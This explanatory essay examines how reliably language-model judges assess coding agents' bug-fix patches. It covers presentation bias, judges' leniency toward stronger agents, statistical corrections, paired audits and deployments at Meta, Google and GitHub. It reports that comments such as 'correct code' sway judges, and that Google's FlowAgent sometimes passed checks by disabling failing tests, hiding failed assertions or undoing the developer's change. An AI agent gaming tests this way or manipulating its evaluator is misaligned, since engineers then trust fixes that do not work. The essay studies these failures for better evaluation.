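Asking the same judge several times reduces random error but can make a bias worse. If a comment leads a judge to accept an invalid patch 70% of the time, the majority of five independent verdicts will accept it 84% of the time. None of these studies tested whether majority voting reduces the effect of presentation, but Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that it often wouldn't. Labeling the first repair as confident in tone raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's repeatability from 66% to 87%, while its accuracy, averaged over both orders, fell from 58% to 53%.

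Using several judges helps if their biases differ. When the repairs had no labels, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B tended to choose the first one and Qwen3-4B the second, so combining the two judges would partly cancel the effect of order. It wouldn't cancel a bias they share, such as their preference for repairs labeled "refined". All six of Moon and colleagues' judges were susceptible to the comment "correct code", although the models came from four companies. Majority voting also doesn't remove errors that depend on the version of the agent under review.

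Zhou and colleagues' ensemble gives one model different instructions instead of combining different models. They didn't test it on altered copies of the same code, so misleading presentation may affect its judgments.

#### Tests, reference patches and explicit criteria

Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging Python programs. The average effect of the six edits fell from 8.4 points to 4.1 on incorrect programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. The judge's average accuracy on the unedited programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. The judge couldn't run the tests, so it had to predict their results. An agent judge could run them, and the results wouldn't depend on the comments in the code.

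A reference patch gives the judge a description of the intended behavior that whoever wrote the new patch can't alter. Earlier experiments found that reference patches can improve accuracy, but Moon and colleagues leave open whether they reduce the effects of presentation.

Explicit criteria don't necessarily remove bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study in which judges that used rubrics still favored output from models in their own family. Judges can interpret a criterion more generously for familiar code, especially if the criterion is broad, such as whether the code is clear.

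More demanding instructions can also make a judge too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on correct and faulty versions of more than 700 short programs. One prompt asked only whether the code met its requirement. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third told the model to explain and fix the code if it judged that the requirement was not met. The models rejected more correct programs when given the more detailed prompts.

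The third prompt asks for a verdict first, then an explanation and a fix, which may encourage a model to look for faults. Jin and Chen propose using the suggested fix as evidence by running both the original program and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests and some additional ones. If the original already passes, the judge's objection needs review before anyone rejects the code.

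## How a fixed judge's errors change from one agent to the next

An easy way to test whether a new version of a coding agent fixes more bugs than the old one is to run both on the same bugs, have one judge assess all the patches, and compare the acceptance rates. But even with the same model and prompt, the judge may accept the new version's bad patches more often than the old version's. Part of the difference in acceptance rates would then come from the judge's errors.

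In the main study of *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (September 2026), Li measured this effect across 35 coding agents and 20 upgrades from one agent to its successor.

### The same judges on 35 agents

Li collected patches that the 35 agents had submitted to SWE-bench Verified. All the agents use mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) that lets the model act only through shell commands. The agents differ in their models, settings and scaffold versions. On the 250 issues Li drew from the benchmark, the share of patches that passed the tests ranged from 20% to 78% across agents.

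Three judges assessed the patches with the patch-only prompt described in the first section. A fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding after about 87% of the patches, so Li reports its results separately. In the table, a bad patch is one that fails the tests.

| Judge | Median false acceptance rate | Range across agents | Median false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 7.5% to 95% | 10% |
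| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 9.5% to 90% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 2% to 69% | 22% |

The judges rejected few good patches but accepted many bad ones. Their error rates varied widely between agents. Some of the extreme rates may be due to small samples, since the strongest agent had only 56 failing patches.

Agents also fail on different issues, which makes their raw false acceptance rates hard to compare. Li therefore measured how much more often a judge accepted one agent's failing patches than other agents' failing patches for the same issues. This difference rose with the agent's solve rate, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.82 across the three judges (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). On the same issues, the judges' false acceptance rates were 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half.

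The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' good patches, but this increase was smaller. The Youden index, which measures how well a judge tells good patches from bad ones, therefore fell as the agents improved, with a mean correlation of −0.75.

Comparing patches for the same issue matters because an issue's difficulty also affects how often judges accept failing patches. They did so 38 to 48 percentage points more often on issues that no other agent had solved than on issues that every other agent had solved. Li had predicted the opposite, after finding that judges of web-browsing agents were more lenient on tasks that other agents had solved. Strong agents fail mostly on hard issues, where these judges are more lenient with all agents, so the raw rates exaggerate the effect of an agent's ability.

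#### Why stronger agents' mistakes are harder to detect

Li doesn't identify the cause. Persuasive messages from the agents can't be responsible, because the judges saw only the issue and the patch.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) offer a plausible explanation in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subjects. Weak models' wrong answers more often had visible flaws, such as contradictory statements, while strong models tended to make one mistake early and reason consistently from it.

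Something similar may happen with code. A weak agent's bad patch might edit an irrelevant function, while a strong agent's might resemble CodeStory's SymPy patch, which is tidy, addresses the right check and is wrong only for inputs that don't appear in the diff. The questions in *Variation in Verification* have definite answers, so unreliable test suites can't explain its result.

Training a judge on old examples doesn't remove the problem. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used answers from older, weaker models to train three models to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. With every model and training method they tried, the judge was 1 to 6 points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. Training on the newer models' answers raised accuracy on those answers in every case, by up to 8 points.

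### Objections to the trend

Errors in the tests could produce a trend like Li's if, as discussed earlier, more of a strong agent's failing patches are actually valid.

To check this, Li gave GPT-5.5 a sample of 489 patches with their issues, reference patches and tests, but without the test results or the judges' verdicts. The sample included 175 failing patches, five from each agent, that at least two of the three judges had accepted. GPT-5.5 considered 41 of these (23%) to be valid fixes, but the share was no higher for strong agents than for weak ones. It also rejected 86 of 175 passing patches that most of the judges had rejected. Some of the apparent false rejections may therefore be correct, because the tests miss real faults in those patches.

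Five patches per agent is a small sample and could have missed a moderate trend. But to explain the whole effect, the labels would have to be wrong much more often for the strong agents' failing patches than for the weak agents'. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of the strong agents' failing patches and 47% of the weak agents'. For the true false acceptance rates to be equal, about 62% of the strong agents' accepted failures would have to be valid fixes, and none of the weak agents'. About 31% of all the accepted failures in Li's sample would then be valid, compared with the 23% that GPT-5.5 reported.

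GPT-5.5 is also a language model and may share the judges' blind spots. Li has prepared patches for two human reviewers, but neither had labeled any when the current version of the paper appeared. Until they do, the trend describes how judges differ from tests, and it is unknown how large it would be if the judges were compared with careful human review.

The trend could also be due to mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold that all 35 agents use. After seeing the first results, Li repeated the test with eight configurations of OpenHands, a more elaborate scaffold. The mean correlation between solve rate and false acceptance was 0.94, and it stayed above 0.9 when Li left out any one configuration. The stronger four had false acceptance rates 18 to 28 points higher than the weaker four. These results make it unlikely that mini-SWE-agent explains the trend, but the follow-up used the same 250 issues,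 so it doesn't show that the trend extends to other bugs.

The judges also had no rubric and no access to the repository. Either might have helped them catch more of the strong agents' mistakes, but Li didn't test whether either would weaken the trend. Still, more evidence doesn't seem to make a judge treat all agents alike. Li also analyzed AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agents' trajectories with expert labels and the verdicts of 15 automatic evaluators. On average, the evaluators accepted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures 5 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and Llama 3.3's 7 points less often. These results fit the trend, but four agents are too few to establish it.

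Li's code and the individual verdicts are not public, so other researchers can't yet check the analysis. They could repeat the experiment, since the agents' patches and test results are available.

### How unequal errors distort a comparison

A little algebra shows what happens when a judge with these errors compares two agents. Let p be the share of an agent's patches that are good, T the judge's acceptance rate for good patches, and F its false acceptance rate. The Youden index is J = T − F. The share of all patches that the judge accepts is

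A = T × p + F × (1 − p) = F + J × p.

If T and F are the same for both agents, subtracting one acceptance rate from the other removes F and leaves

A(new) − A(old) = J × (p(new) − p(old)).

The judge then ranks the agents in the right order but shrinks the gap between them. With a Youden index of 0.25, a true gap of 4 points appears as a gap of 1 point.

If the error rates differ, the new agent's acceptance rate changes by an extra amount:

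d = (T(new) − T(old)) × p(new) + (F(new) − F(old)) × (1 − p(new)).

The judged gain is now J(old) × (p(new) − p(old)) + d. When two agents are close in ability, the first term is small and d can easily be larger.

Suppose an old agent solves 70% of issues and a new one solves 74%. The judge accepts 90% of the old agent's good patches and 65% of its bad ones. The table compares a judge that keeps the same error rates for the new agent with one that accepts 70% of its bad patches.

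| Share of all patches | Old agent | New agent, same error rates | New agent, 70% of bad patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good patches | 70.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Good and accepted | 63.0% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Bad and accepted | 19.5% | 16.9% | 18.2% |
| All accepted | 82.5% | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| Judged gain over the old agent | | 1.0 points | 2.3 points |

Here d is 0.05 × 0.26, or 1.3 points, which happens to bring the judged gain closer to the true 4 points. If the new agent also solved 70% of issues, the same leniency would make it look 1.5 points better than the old one. If the judge accepted only 60% of the new agent's bad patches, it would accept 82.2% of that agent's patches overall, and the new agent would appear slightly worse than the old one despite solving more issues.

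Such reversals can happen even when a judge's overall agreement with the correct labels is high. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with the labels 85% of the time can score a model up to 15 points too high or too low. It could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so its ranking is only guaranteed for models more than 30 points apart. To guarantee the order of models 2 points apart, it would need to agree with the labels more than 99% of the time on each model.

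A judge's errors can even reverse the ranking completely. Suppose a judge model grades answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, and every model under test correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The better a model is, the more often it disagrees with the judge, and the lower it scores. This case is extreme, because a judge of patches doesn't usually compare them with its own fix, but it shows why a judge's mistakes can count against the best agent in particular.

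### Decisions about real upgrades

Before collecting any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of agents, each pairing an agent with its successor or a close variant. Twelve were model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and the rest changed the scaffold, the settings or the model variant. The tests showed a clear improvement for nine pairs, with a 95% interval that excluded zero, and were inconclusive for the other eleven.

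The three judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well overall, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.71 to 0.79. But across 60 comparisons between pairs of agents, the judged gain differed from the gain measured by tests by 3.8 points on average and 11.6 at worst. Half of the gains measured by tests were smaller than 5 points. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's unequal error rates for the two agents contributed detectably to the discrepancy. This happened in about 1% of comparisons in a simulation where the judge treated every agent's patches for an issue alike.

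In eight comparisons, the judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the tests could not establish. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved to a newer version of the scaffold and a higher effort setting. Its solve rate on the tests changed by −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4. The estimated gain was 8.0 points with GPT-5 mini as the judge and 9.6 with GPT-6 Sol, both with intervals well above zero. In another three comparisons, the judge missed an improvement that the tests had detected. No judge confidently rated an agent higher when the tests had shown it to be clearly worse.

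The eight declarations may not all be wrong. In six of them the new agent did slightly better on the tests, and testing on more issues might have confirmed the improvement. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) compared every pair of the ten highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified. After giving each repository equal weight and requiring a gap of at least 2 points, Huang could not establish which agent was better in 39 of the 45 pairs. The judges' main fault in Li's study was therefore false confidence about differences too small for a few hundred tests to settle.

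The judges disagreed with the tests in 11 of 60 comparisons (18%), compared with about 33% for the simulated judge that treated all agents alike. The simulated judge shrinks every gap between agents, so it misses many real improvements. The judges' leniency toward stronger agents widens the gaps again, which recovers some of those improvements but also leads the judges to report others without good evidence.

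#### Close pairs of customer-service agents

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, also found that a judge can rank agents well overall but misorder close pairs. They tested 25 configurations of customer-service agents in conversations with simulated users. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the full conversation and the agent's tool calls. Its ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by task success, which was measured mostly by automatic checks of the final database. But it ranked the less successful agent higher in 31% of pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 points, compared with under 1% of pairs with wider gaps.

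With gaps this narrow, the measured success rates are noisy too, so the judge may have been right about some of the 31%. Bodhwani and colleagues also found that the judge's scores, relative to GPT-5.5's, were 0.75 points higher for Claude agents than for other agents on a seven-point scale. An upgrade to a model from the judge's own family could therefore look better than it is.

Using more judges didn't help much. Averaging four judges in *GAUGE* left the error on close pairs at 31%, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. In Li's study, a majority vote of the three judges still had detectably unequal errors in 11 of 20 pairs. *GAUGE* got better results by refusing to choose when the gap between two scores was within the judge's own noise, which cut the error to 15% on the remaining pairs.

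#### When the judge applies a different standard

The worst reversal Li found came from *τ*-bench, another benchmark of simulated customer service. On its retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 71% of the time and GPT-4o 62%, but GPT-6 Sol, as the judge, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points (interval 11.8 to 24.1).

The store's policy forbids agents to send the customer a message and call a tool in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The benchmark's reward doesn't depend on the rule, but the judge's prompt required the agent to follow the policy. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, cited the rule in nearly a third of its rejections of successful Claude conversations and in none of its rejections of successful GPT-4o conversations.

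GPT-6 Sol's judgment was arguably right about the policy, but it measured something other than the reward. The same problem can arise with bug fixes if the rubric penalizes unneeded changes and a new agent tends to tidy the surrounding code. The judge's scores may then suggest that the new agent fixes fewer bugs than the old one when it actually fixes more. Scoring the fix separately from the unneeded changes would reveal this.

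### Correcting with the old agent's error rates

A team that has labeled some of its old agent's patches knows the judge's error rates for that agent. It may be tempted to use them to correct the new agent's score. The standard formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, rearranges the earlier equation:

estimated p(new) = (A(new) − F(old)) ÷ J(old).

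If the error rates haven't changed, the formula recovers the true solve rate. In the worked example it gives (0.835 − 0.65) ÷ 0.25, or 74%. But if the judge accepts 70% of the new agent's bad patches, the formula gives (0.848 − 0.65) ÷ 0.25, or about 79%. That is about 5 points too high, and it turns a true gain of 4 points into an apparent gain of 9. The uncorrected gain was 2.3 points, which is off by only 1.7.

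The correction fails because it divides the extra term d, along with everything else, by the Youden index. For a judge with an index of 0.25, this multiplies d by four. In this example, a rise of only 2.3 percentage points in the false acceptance rate makes the corrected gain as inaccurate as the uncorrected one.

Li found this on almost every upgrade. Applying the old agent's error rates made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases and raised the mean error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges' median Youden indices on these pairs were only 0.19 to 0.38, so the formula greatly magnified small changes. In 35% of the cases it gave a solve rate below 0% or above 100%, which Li replaced with 0% or 100%.

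Sampling noise accounts for part of this increase, because the formula also magnifies any error in the estimated rates. When Li simulated a judge that treated all agents alike, the correction made the mean error about 1.7 times as large, compared with the fivefold increase observed. The correction may add less error when the judge is better. For Claude Opus 5.5, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the patches it assessed before the outage.

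Huang's results appear to favor correction, but Li's do not. On AgentRewardBench, Huang trained a statistical model to predict the experts' labels from a judge's verdicts and the type of task, leaving out one agent at a time. Its predictions for the left-out agent were better than the raw verdicts in all eight tests, which covered two automatic evaluators and four agents. Li used the same collection of trajectories and found that correcting with another agent's error rates increased the mean comparison error from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

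The two results measure different things. Huang scored the prediction for each trajectory with the Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A raw verdict counts as a fully confident prediction, so replacing it with a probability tends to improve the score even if the comparison between agents gets no better. Huang also learned the correction from three agents, which may carry over to other agents better than error rates learned from one. The choice of labels affected the comparison too, since experts put Claude 3.7 Sonnet narrowly ahead of GPT-4o, while GPT-4o mini's verdicts put GPT-4o first.

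*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a more flexible correction, which builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between groups of outputs. A team could group patches by repository or by size. This would help if the groups explained why the judge's errors differ, but not if the new agent's bad patches were more convincing within each group.

Some teams also check a judge by periodically having it reassess a fixed set of labeled patches. This can reveal that a provider has changed the underlying model, but not how the judge handles a new agent, because the set contains none of that agent's patches. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) makes a related point with a mathematical model of repeated checks. In that model, the chance of a false acceptance depends on the particular error, so teams have to measure it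 on the errors that the agent under review makes.

### Auditing both agents' patches

Li recommends a paired audit. The team draws issues at random, obtains reliable labels for both agents' patches on each one, and compares the agents on those issues. The team can then use the judge's verdicts on the remaining issues to make the comparison more precise.

Prediction-powered inference combines the labels with the judge's verdicts. On the audited issues, the team calculates the gain once from the labels and once from the verdicts. Subtracting the second gain from the first gives an estimate of the judge's error, which the team adds to the judged gain on the full set. In the worked example, the judged gain is 2.3 points. If the gain on the audited issues is 1.7 points larger by the labels than by the verdicts, the corrected gain is 4.0 points. This works no matter how the judge's errors vary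 between agents, because the labels come from the patches under comparison.

However, a small audit estimates the judge's error imprecisely, and adding that estimate can introduce more noise than the verdicts remove. The tuned version of the method therefore weights the verdicts. If they contain little information about the difference between the agents, the weight falls toward zero and the result depends almost entirely on the labels.

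Li simulated audits of 80 issues for the 20 upgrades. With labels alone, the 95% interval for the gain was 14.9 points wide on average. The basic method widened it to 19.8 points, and the tuned version narrowed it to 14.2, a reduction of only about 5%. The intervals from labels alone and from the tuned method contained the gain measured on all the issues about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for intervals based on the judge alone.

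The saving is small because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same issues. The comparison depends only on the issues that one version solves and the other does not, and on those the judge has to tell a good patch from a bad one for the same bug. Across the upgrades, the median correlation between judge and tests was 0.31 for a single agent's results but only 0.21 for the difference between two agents. With a correlation of r, adding the judge's verdicts helps at most as much as multiplying the number of labels by 1 ÷ (1 − r²), which is an increase of less than 5% for r = 0.21.

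Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts it uses. In their experiments on general-knowledge questions and chat answers, larger savings were rare and occurred only when strong models judged much weaker ones. A team testing a new frontier agent is unlikely to have a judge that much stronger than the agent.

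An audit can therefore require many labels. Suppose two versions get different results on 25% of issues and their true solve rates differ by 5 points. By Li's formula, a team would need labels for about 780 issues to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference on future bugs. With a judge as informative as the typical one in Li's study, the team would still need labels for about 740, more than the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

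## Judges inside companies' repair and review systems

In a company's repair system, a judge's verdict can determine whether an engineer sees a patch. Meta and Google have published results from judges used this way, and GitHub has published results for the related task of reviewing pull requests.

### Meta's repair system

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example at Meta. When a test fails in merged code, a bot files a task, and an agent built on Meta's Llama models writes a patch using feedback from static analysis and test runs. The patch must make the failing test pass before it goes to the judge. If the judge accepts it, the system runs a wider set of builds and tests, and then an engineer reviews it. The system logs and discards any patch the judge rejects.

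The judge is a relatively small Llama model that sees only the patch. Its prompt contains ten examples of acceptable patches and ten of unacceptable ones, and it answers with a reason and a 0 or a 1. It judges whether an engineer would be likely to accept the patch, so it may reject a working fix for using an outdated library or making unwanted style changes.

Engineers labeled 244 of the agent's patches to test the judge. The counts below follow from the published figures.

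| Engineers' label | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 46 | 11 |
| Unacceptable | 115 | 72 |

The judge rejected 19% of the acceptable patches and accepted 61% of the unacceptable ones. Maddila and colleagues emphasize that 87% of its rejections were correct. (Their results table gives this figure for acceptances, but the counts in their text show that it belongs to rejections.) However, 77% of the patches were unacceptable, so rejecting patches at random would have been right 77% of the time. The figure is also a poor measure of how well the judge met their main aim, which was to spare engineers bad patches. The judge caught only 39% of those, and 29% of the patches it accepted were acceptable, compared with 23% of all patches.

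From February to April 2025, the system sent engineers 1,589 patches. The engineers reviewed 1,285 and merged 405, about a quarter of those sent. Maddila and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge and the other checks catch poor patches. But they don't report how many patches the judge discarded, or what the merge rate would have been without it.

In a sample of 100 comments from engineers, 47 were about tests that someone had already fixed or that failed only some of the time. A judge that sees only the patch can't detect either problem, so Meta added ordinary checks. The system now reruns the test before the agent starts, to confirm that it fails consistently, and looks for a human fix already attached to the task. Engineers also complained that the agent sometimes just reversed the change that had broken the test, so Meta wrote a program that measures how close a patch is to a reversal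 of that change.

### Google's filters

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that run before and after Google's repair agent. Before the agent starts, Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the bug report and estimates the probability that the agent will succeed. The system skips the bug if that probability is below 0.5. After the agent finishes, ordinary programs remove patches that don't build, patches that break closely related tests, and patches for which the agent's last test run failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judges the remaining patches.

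This judge needs no reference patch, unlike the one in Google's rubric study. In the first call, the model writes a "fix specification", a free-form rubric based on the bug report and the original contents of the files that the patch edits. In the second call, it receives the specification, the bug report, the patch and the agent's test results, and returns a verdict, an explanation and a confidence score. A rejected patch scores zero, while an accepted patch gets a score based on the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its response.

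The main test used 174 bugs reported by people. The agent attempted each bug 20 times, and hidden tests determined which patches worked. Only 19% of the patches that reached the judge worked. The judge accepted 76% of the working patches and 42% of the failing ones. Another version of the judge, which read the agent's whole trajectory but had no specification, accepted 93% of the failing patches. Because the two versions differ in both respects, the comparison doesn't show whether the specification lowered false acceptances or the trajectory raised them. Cambronero and colleagues also give lower false acceptance rates, 28% and 64%, apparently because those rates include patches that earlier checks had removed.

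The confidence score was more useful than the yes-or-no verdict. Both columns in this table are averages over bugs, so easy bugs with many working patches don't dominate them.

| Filter after builds and tests | Remaining patches that work | Chance that a working patch gets through |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 14% | Not reported |
| Judge's yes or no | 16% | 54% |
| Top 25% of scores | 21% | 36% |
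| Top 10% of scores | 29% | 16% |

The strictest setting doubles the success rate but loses about five in six working patches. The published rates imply that the system also skipped 30 of the 47 bugs that the agent could fix at least once in 20 attempts, along with 106 of the other 127. With both filters on and the strictest cutoff, about half of the remaining patches worked, but they covered only 12 of the 174 bugs.

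A judge wrongly accepted one patch because of an error in the specification. The bug report asked for amounts without decimals in one case, but the agent changed a constant that affected every case. The specification named the right function but left out the restriction to that one case, so the patch failed none of the judge's criteria.

Google also ran the judge live on 198 crashes caused by null pointers (references to missing objects). After filtering, a majority vote chose one patch per bug for the code's owner to review. Of the patches that passed the builds and tests, 38% were correct, compared with 62% of the highest-scoring tenth. The plain verdict again added little.

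A good test can make the judge less necessary. For 50 sanitizer bugs that came with a test reproducing the fault, half of the test-passing patches were correct, as were 62% of the top tenth by score. If a developer looked at four test-passing patches for the same bug, the chance that at least one was correct was 74%, higher than the rate for the filtered patches, but this takes more of the developer's time.

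#### A system without a judge

Google's FlowAgent repairs tests that fail before a developer merges a change. Ziftci, Greene and colleagues (2026) report in *Catching Developers in the Flow* that its fixes must pass the tests and satisfy a few simple rules, but no judge assesses them. Some of the fixes it posted disabled the failing test, hid a failed assertion inside an error handler, or undid the developer's change. Ziftci and colleagues are adding a step to detect removed tests and reversed changes.

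Any such step has to be fast, because half of developers make their next edit within 27 minutes of the failure and FlowAgent already takes a median of 10 minutes to produce a fix. The system has dropped 126,310 finished fixes because the developer had already edited or submitted the change.

### GitHub's code reviewers

Code reviewers look for defects in any code change, not just bug fixes. Their work overlaps with judging a bug fix, but a reviewer may find nothing wrong with tidy code that leaves the reported bug in place. AI reviewers are already common. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that by March 2026 Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub.

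In October 2026, GitHub introduced a benchmark for these reviewers. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes it as using representative pull requests and an answer key drawn from several sources. The choice of sources affects the scores, because a reviewer gets no credit for a real bug missing from the key and has an advantage if its own earlier findings helped to build the key.

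Other benchmarks build their answer keys differently. *CRBugBench*, introduced in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), contains 1,800 review tasks with bugs that people have verified, some from one large company's private code. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) relies on what pull request authors chose to fix, which gives it more than 500,000 examples. These authors know their own code, but they may ignore a real bug or make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer. LangChain's separate benchmark, also called ReviewBench, uses a language model to compare each review with a curated list of issues.

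GitHub tested combinations of AI reviewers on its benchmark of 219 proposed changes, according to *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026). At a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best setup with one model caught 61.3%. GitHub then offered three tiers of review.

| Tier | Reviewers | Estimated share of issues caught | Median cost | Median time |
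|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4, with voting | 57% | $0.19 | About 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 3, plus a checker | 61% | $1.18 | About 4 minutes |
| Max | 8, plus a checker | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

Lite publishes a comment only if enough reviewers report the same issue, so it can leave out a real bug that only one reviewer noticed. In the other tiers, an additional model checks the findings and can read files outside the change. In one case, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but another file already handled that situation, so Copilot had a reason to drop the warning.

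The extra issues become more expensive to catch. If every change contained one issue, moving 100 reviews from Lite to Balanced would catch about 4 more issues for $99, or roughly $25 each. Moving them from Balanced to Max would catch another 6 for $672, or $112 each. The comparison is rough because GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests and Max on 30,000 internal reviews. Adding reviewers may not be the best use of the money. On *CRBugBench*, prompts that encouraged a reviewer to explore the code improved results by 5.8% at 1.1 times the cost, while using several agents improved them by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost.

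### Choosing a threshold by cost

Suppose a judge gives each patch a calibrated probability q of being valid. Let C be the cost of wrongly accepting a patch and R the cost of wrongly rejecting one. Accepting the patch has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C, and rejecting it has an expected cost of q × R. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

q > C ÷ (C + R).

If a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection are equally harmful, the cutoff is 0.5. If a wrong acceptance is ten times as harmful, as it might be when nobody reviews accepted patches, the cutoff rises to 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91. If a wrong rejection is ten times as harmful, as it might be when an engineer reads every accepted patch, the cutoff falls to 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09.

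In an invented example, a judge scores 100 patches, of which 65 are valid. It gives 40 of them 0.95, 20 of them 0.80, 10 of them 0.60, 10 of them 0.30, and 20 of them 0.10. The scores are calibrated, so the fraction of valid patches at each score equals that score. For example, 38 of the 40 patches that score 0.95 are valid. The less serious error has a loss of 1 unit.

| Patches accepted | Invalid accepted | Valid rejected | Cost if errors are equal | Cost if wrong acceptance is 10 times worse | Cost if wrong rejection is 10 times worse |
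|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35 | 0 | 35 | 350 | 35 |
| 0.30 or higher | 17 | 2 | 19 | 172 | 37 |
| 0.60 or higher | 10 | 5 | 15 | 105 | 60 |
| 0.80 or higher | 6 | 11 | 17 | 71 | 116 |
| 0.95 or higher | 2 | 27 | 29 | 47 | 272 |
| None | 0 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 650 |

When wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally bad, it is best to accept patches that score 0.60 or higher. When a wrong acceptance is ten times worse, the best cutoff is 0.95, although the judge then rejects 27 valid patches. In that case, a cutoff of 0.80 would be worse than rejecting every patch. When a wrong rejection is ten times worse, engineers should see all the patches, and the judge isn't worth using as a filter.

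The formula requires calibrated probabilities, and Cambronero and colleagues note that their confidence score isn't a well-defined probability. A team using such a score has to label a sample of patches and find the score at which about 10 in 11 are valid. Google's study used percentile cutoffs, which control how many patches engineers read but don't guarantee their quality, since even a poor batch has a top tenth. On the human-reported bugs, about half of the patches that passed the strictest combination were still failures, so none of the tested settings met the 10 in 11 threshold for merging without review.

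Meta's judge gives only a yes or a no, so the only choice is whether to use it. On the labeled patches, it prevented 72 wrong acceptances and caused 11 wrong rejections. It is therefore worth using if losing a good patch is less than about 6.5 times as bad as showing an engineer a bad one.

### What deployment data leave out

To set a threshold based on the consequences of its judge's errors, a company has to know how often the judge rejects valid patches, which normal use doesn't show. Meta's figures for patches published, reviewed and merged would be the same whether the judge had discarded 10 good patches or 500.

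A company can estimate how many valid patches its judge rejects by sending engineers a random sample of the rejected patches without revealing the verdicts. Suppose the judge has rejected 800 patches, and engineers review 40 of them and find 5 valid. The best estimate is that 100 of the 800 were valid, but the 95% interval runs from about 30 to 210. Even a small sample can reveal a serious problem, though it can't measure the loss precisely. In Google's study of null pointer crashes, the researchers labeled patches that code owners hadn't reviewed. Those labels supply some of the missing judgments but may not match what the owners would have decided.

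Outcomes for the patches that engineers do see are also unreliable. FlowAgent posted fixes to 295,508 changes, and developers applied them to 28,554, or 10%. Yet three experienced developers assessed the agent on 195 failures before its release and considered 67% of its fixes correct. The two samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from fixes that nobody looked at, since developers previewed only 22% of those posted. Ziftci and colleagues also found that some developers read a correct fix and typed it in by hand, which the usage data count as not applied.

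Counting merged fixes can overstate success, just as low use can understate it. Some engineers at Meta merged incomplete fixes because the fixes improved on the existing code. *Merged, Not Measured* describes a project owner who opened an agent's 19-line performance fix and merged it four minutes later, with no review or comment. METR's study of maintainers showed that even careful review isn't fully consistent.

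Meta confirms that the test that had failed now passes on the main branch before it closes a task, but a patch that fixes only the bug's symptom can pass the test too. Companies can find some of the remaining wrongly accepted patches later, when an engineer reverts one or a user reports the same bug again.
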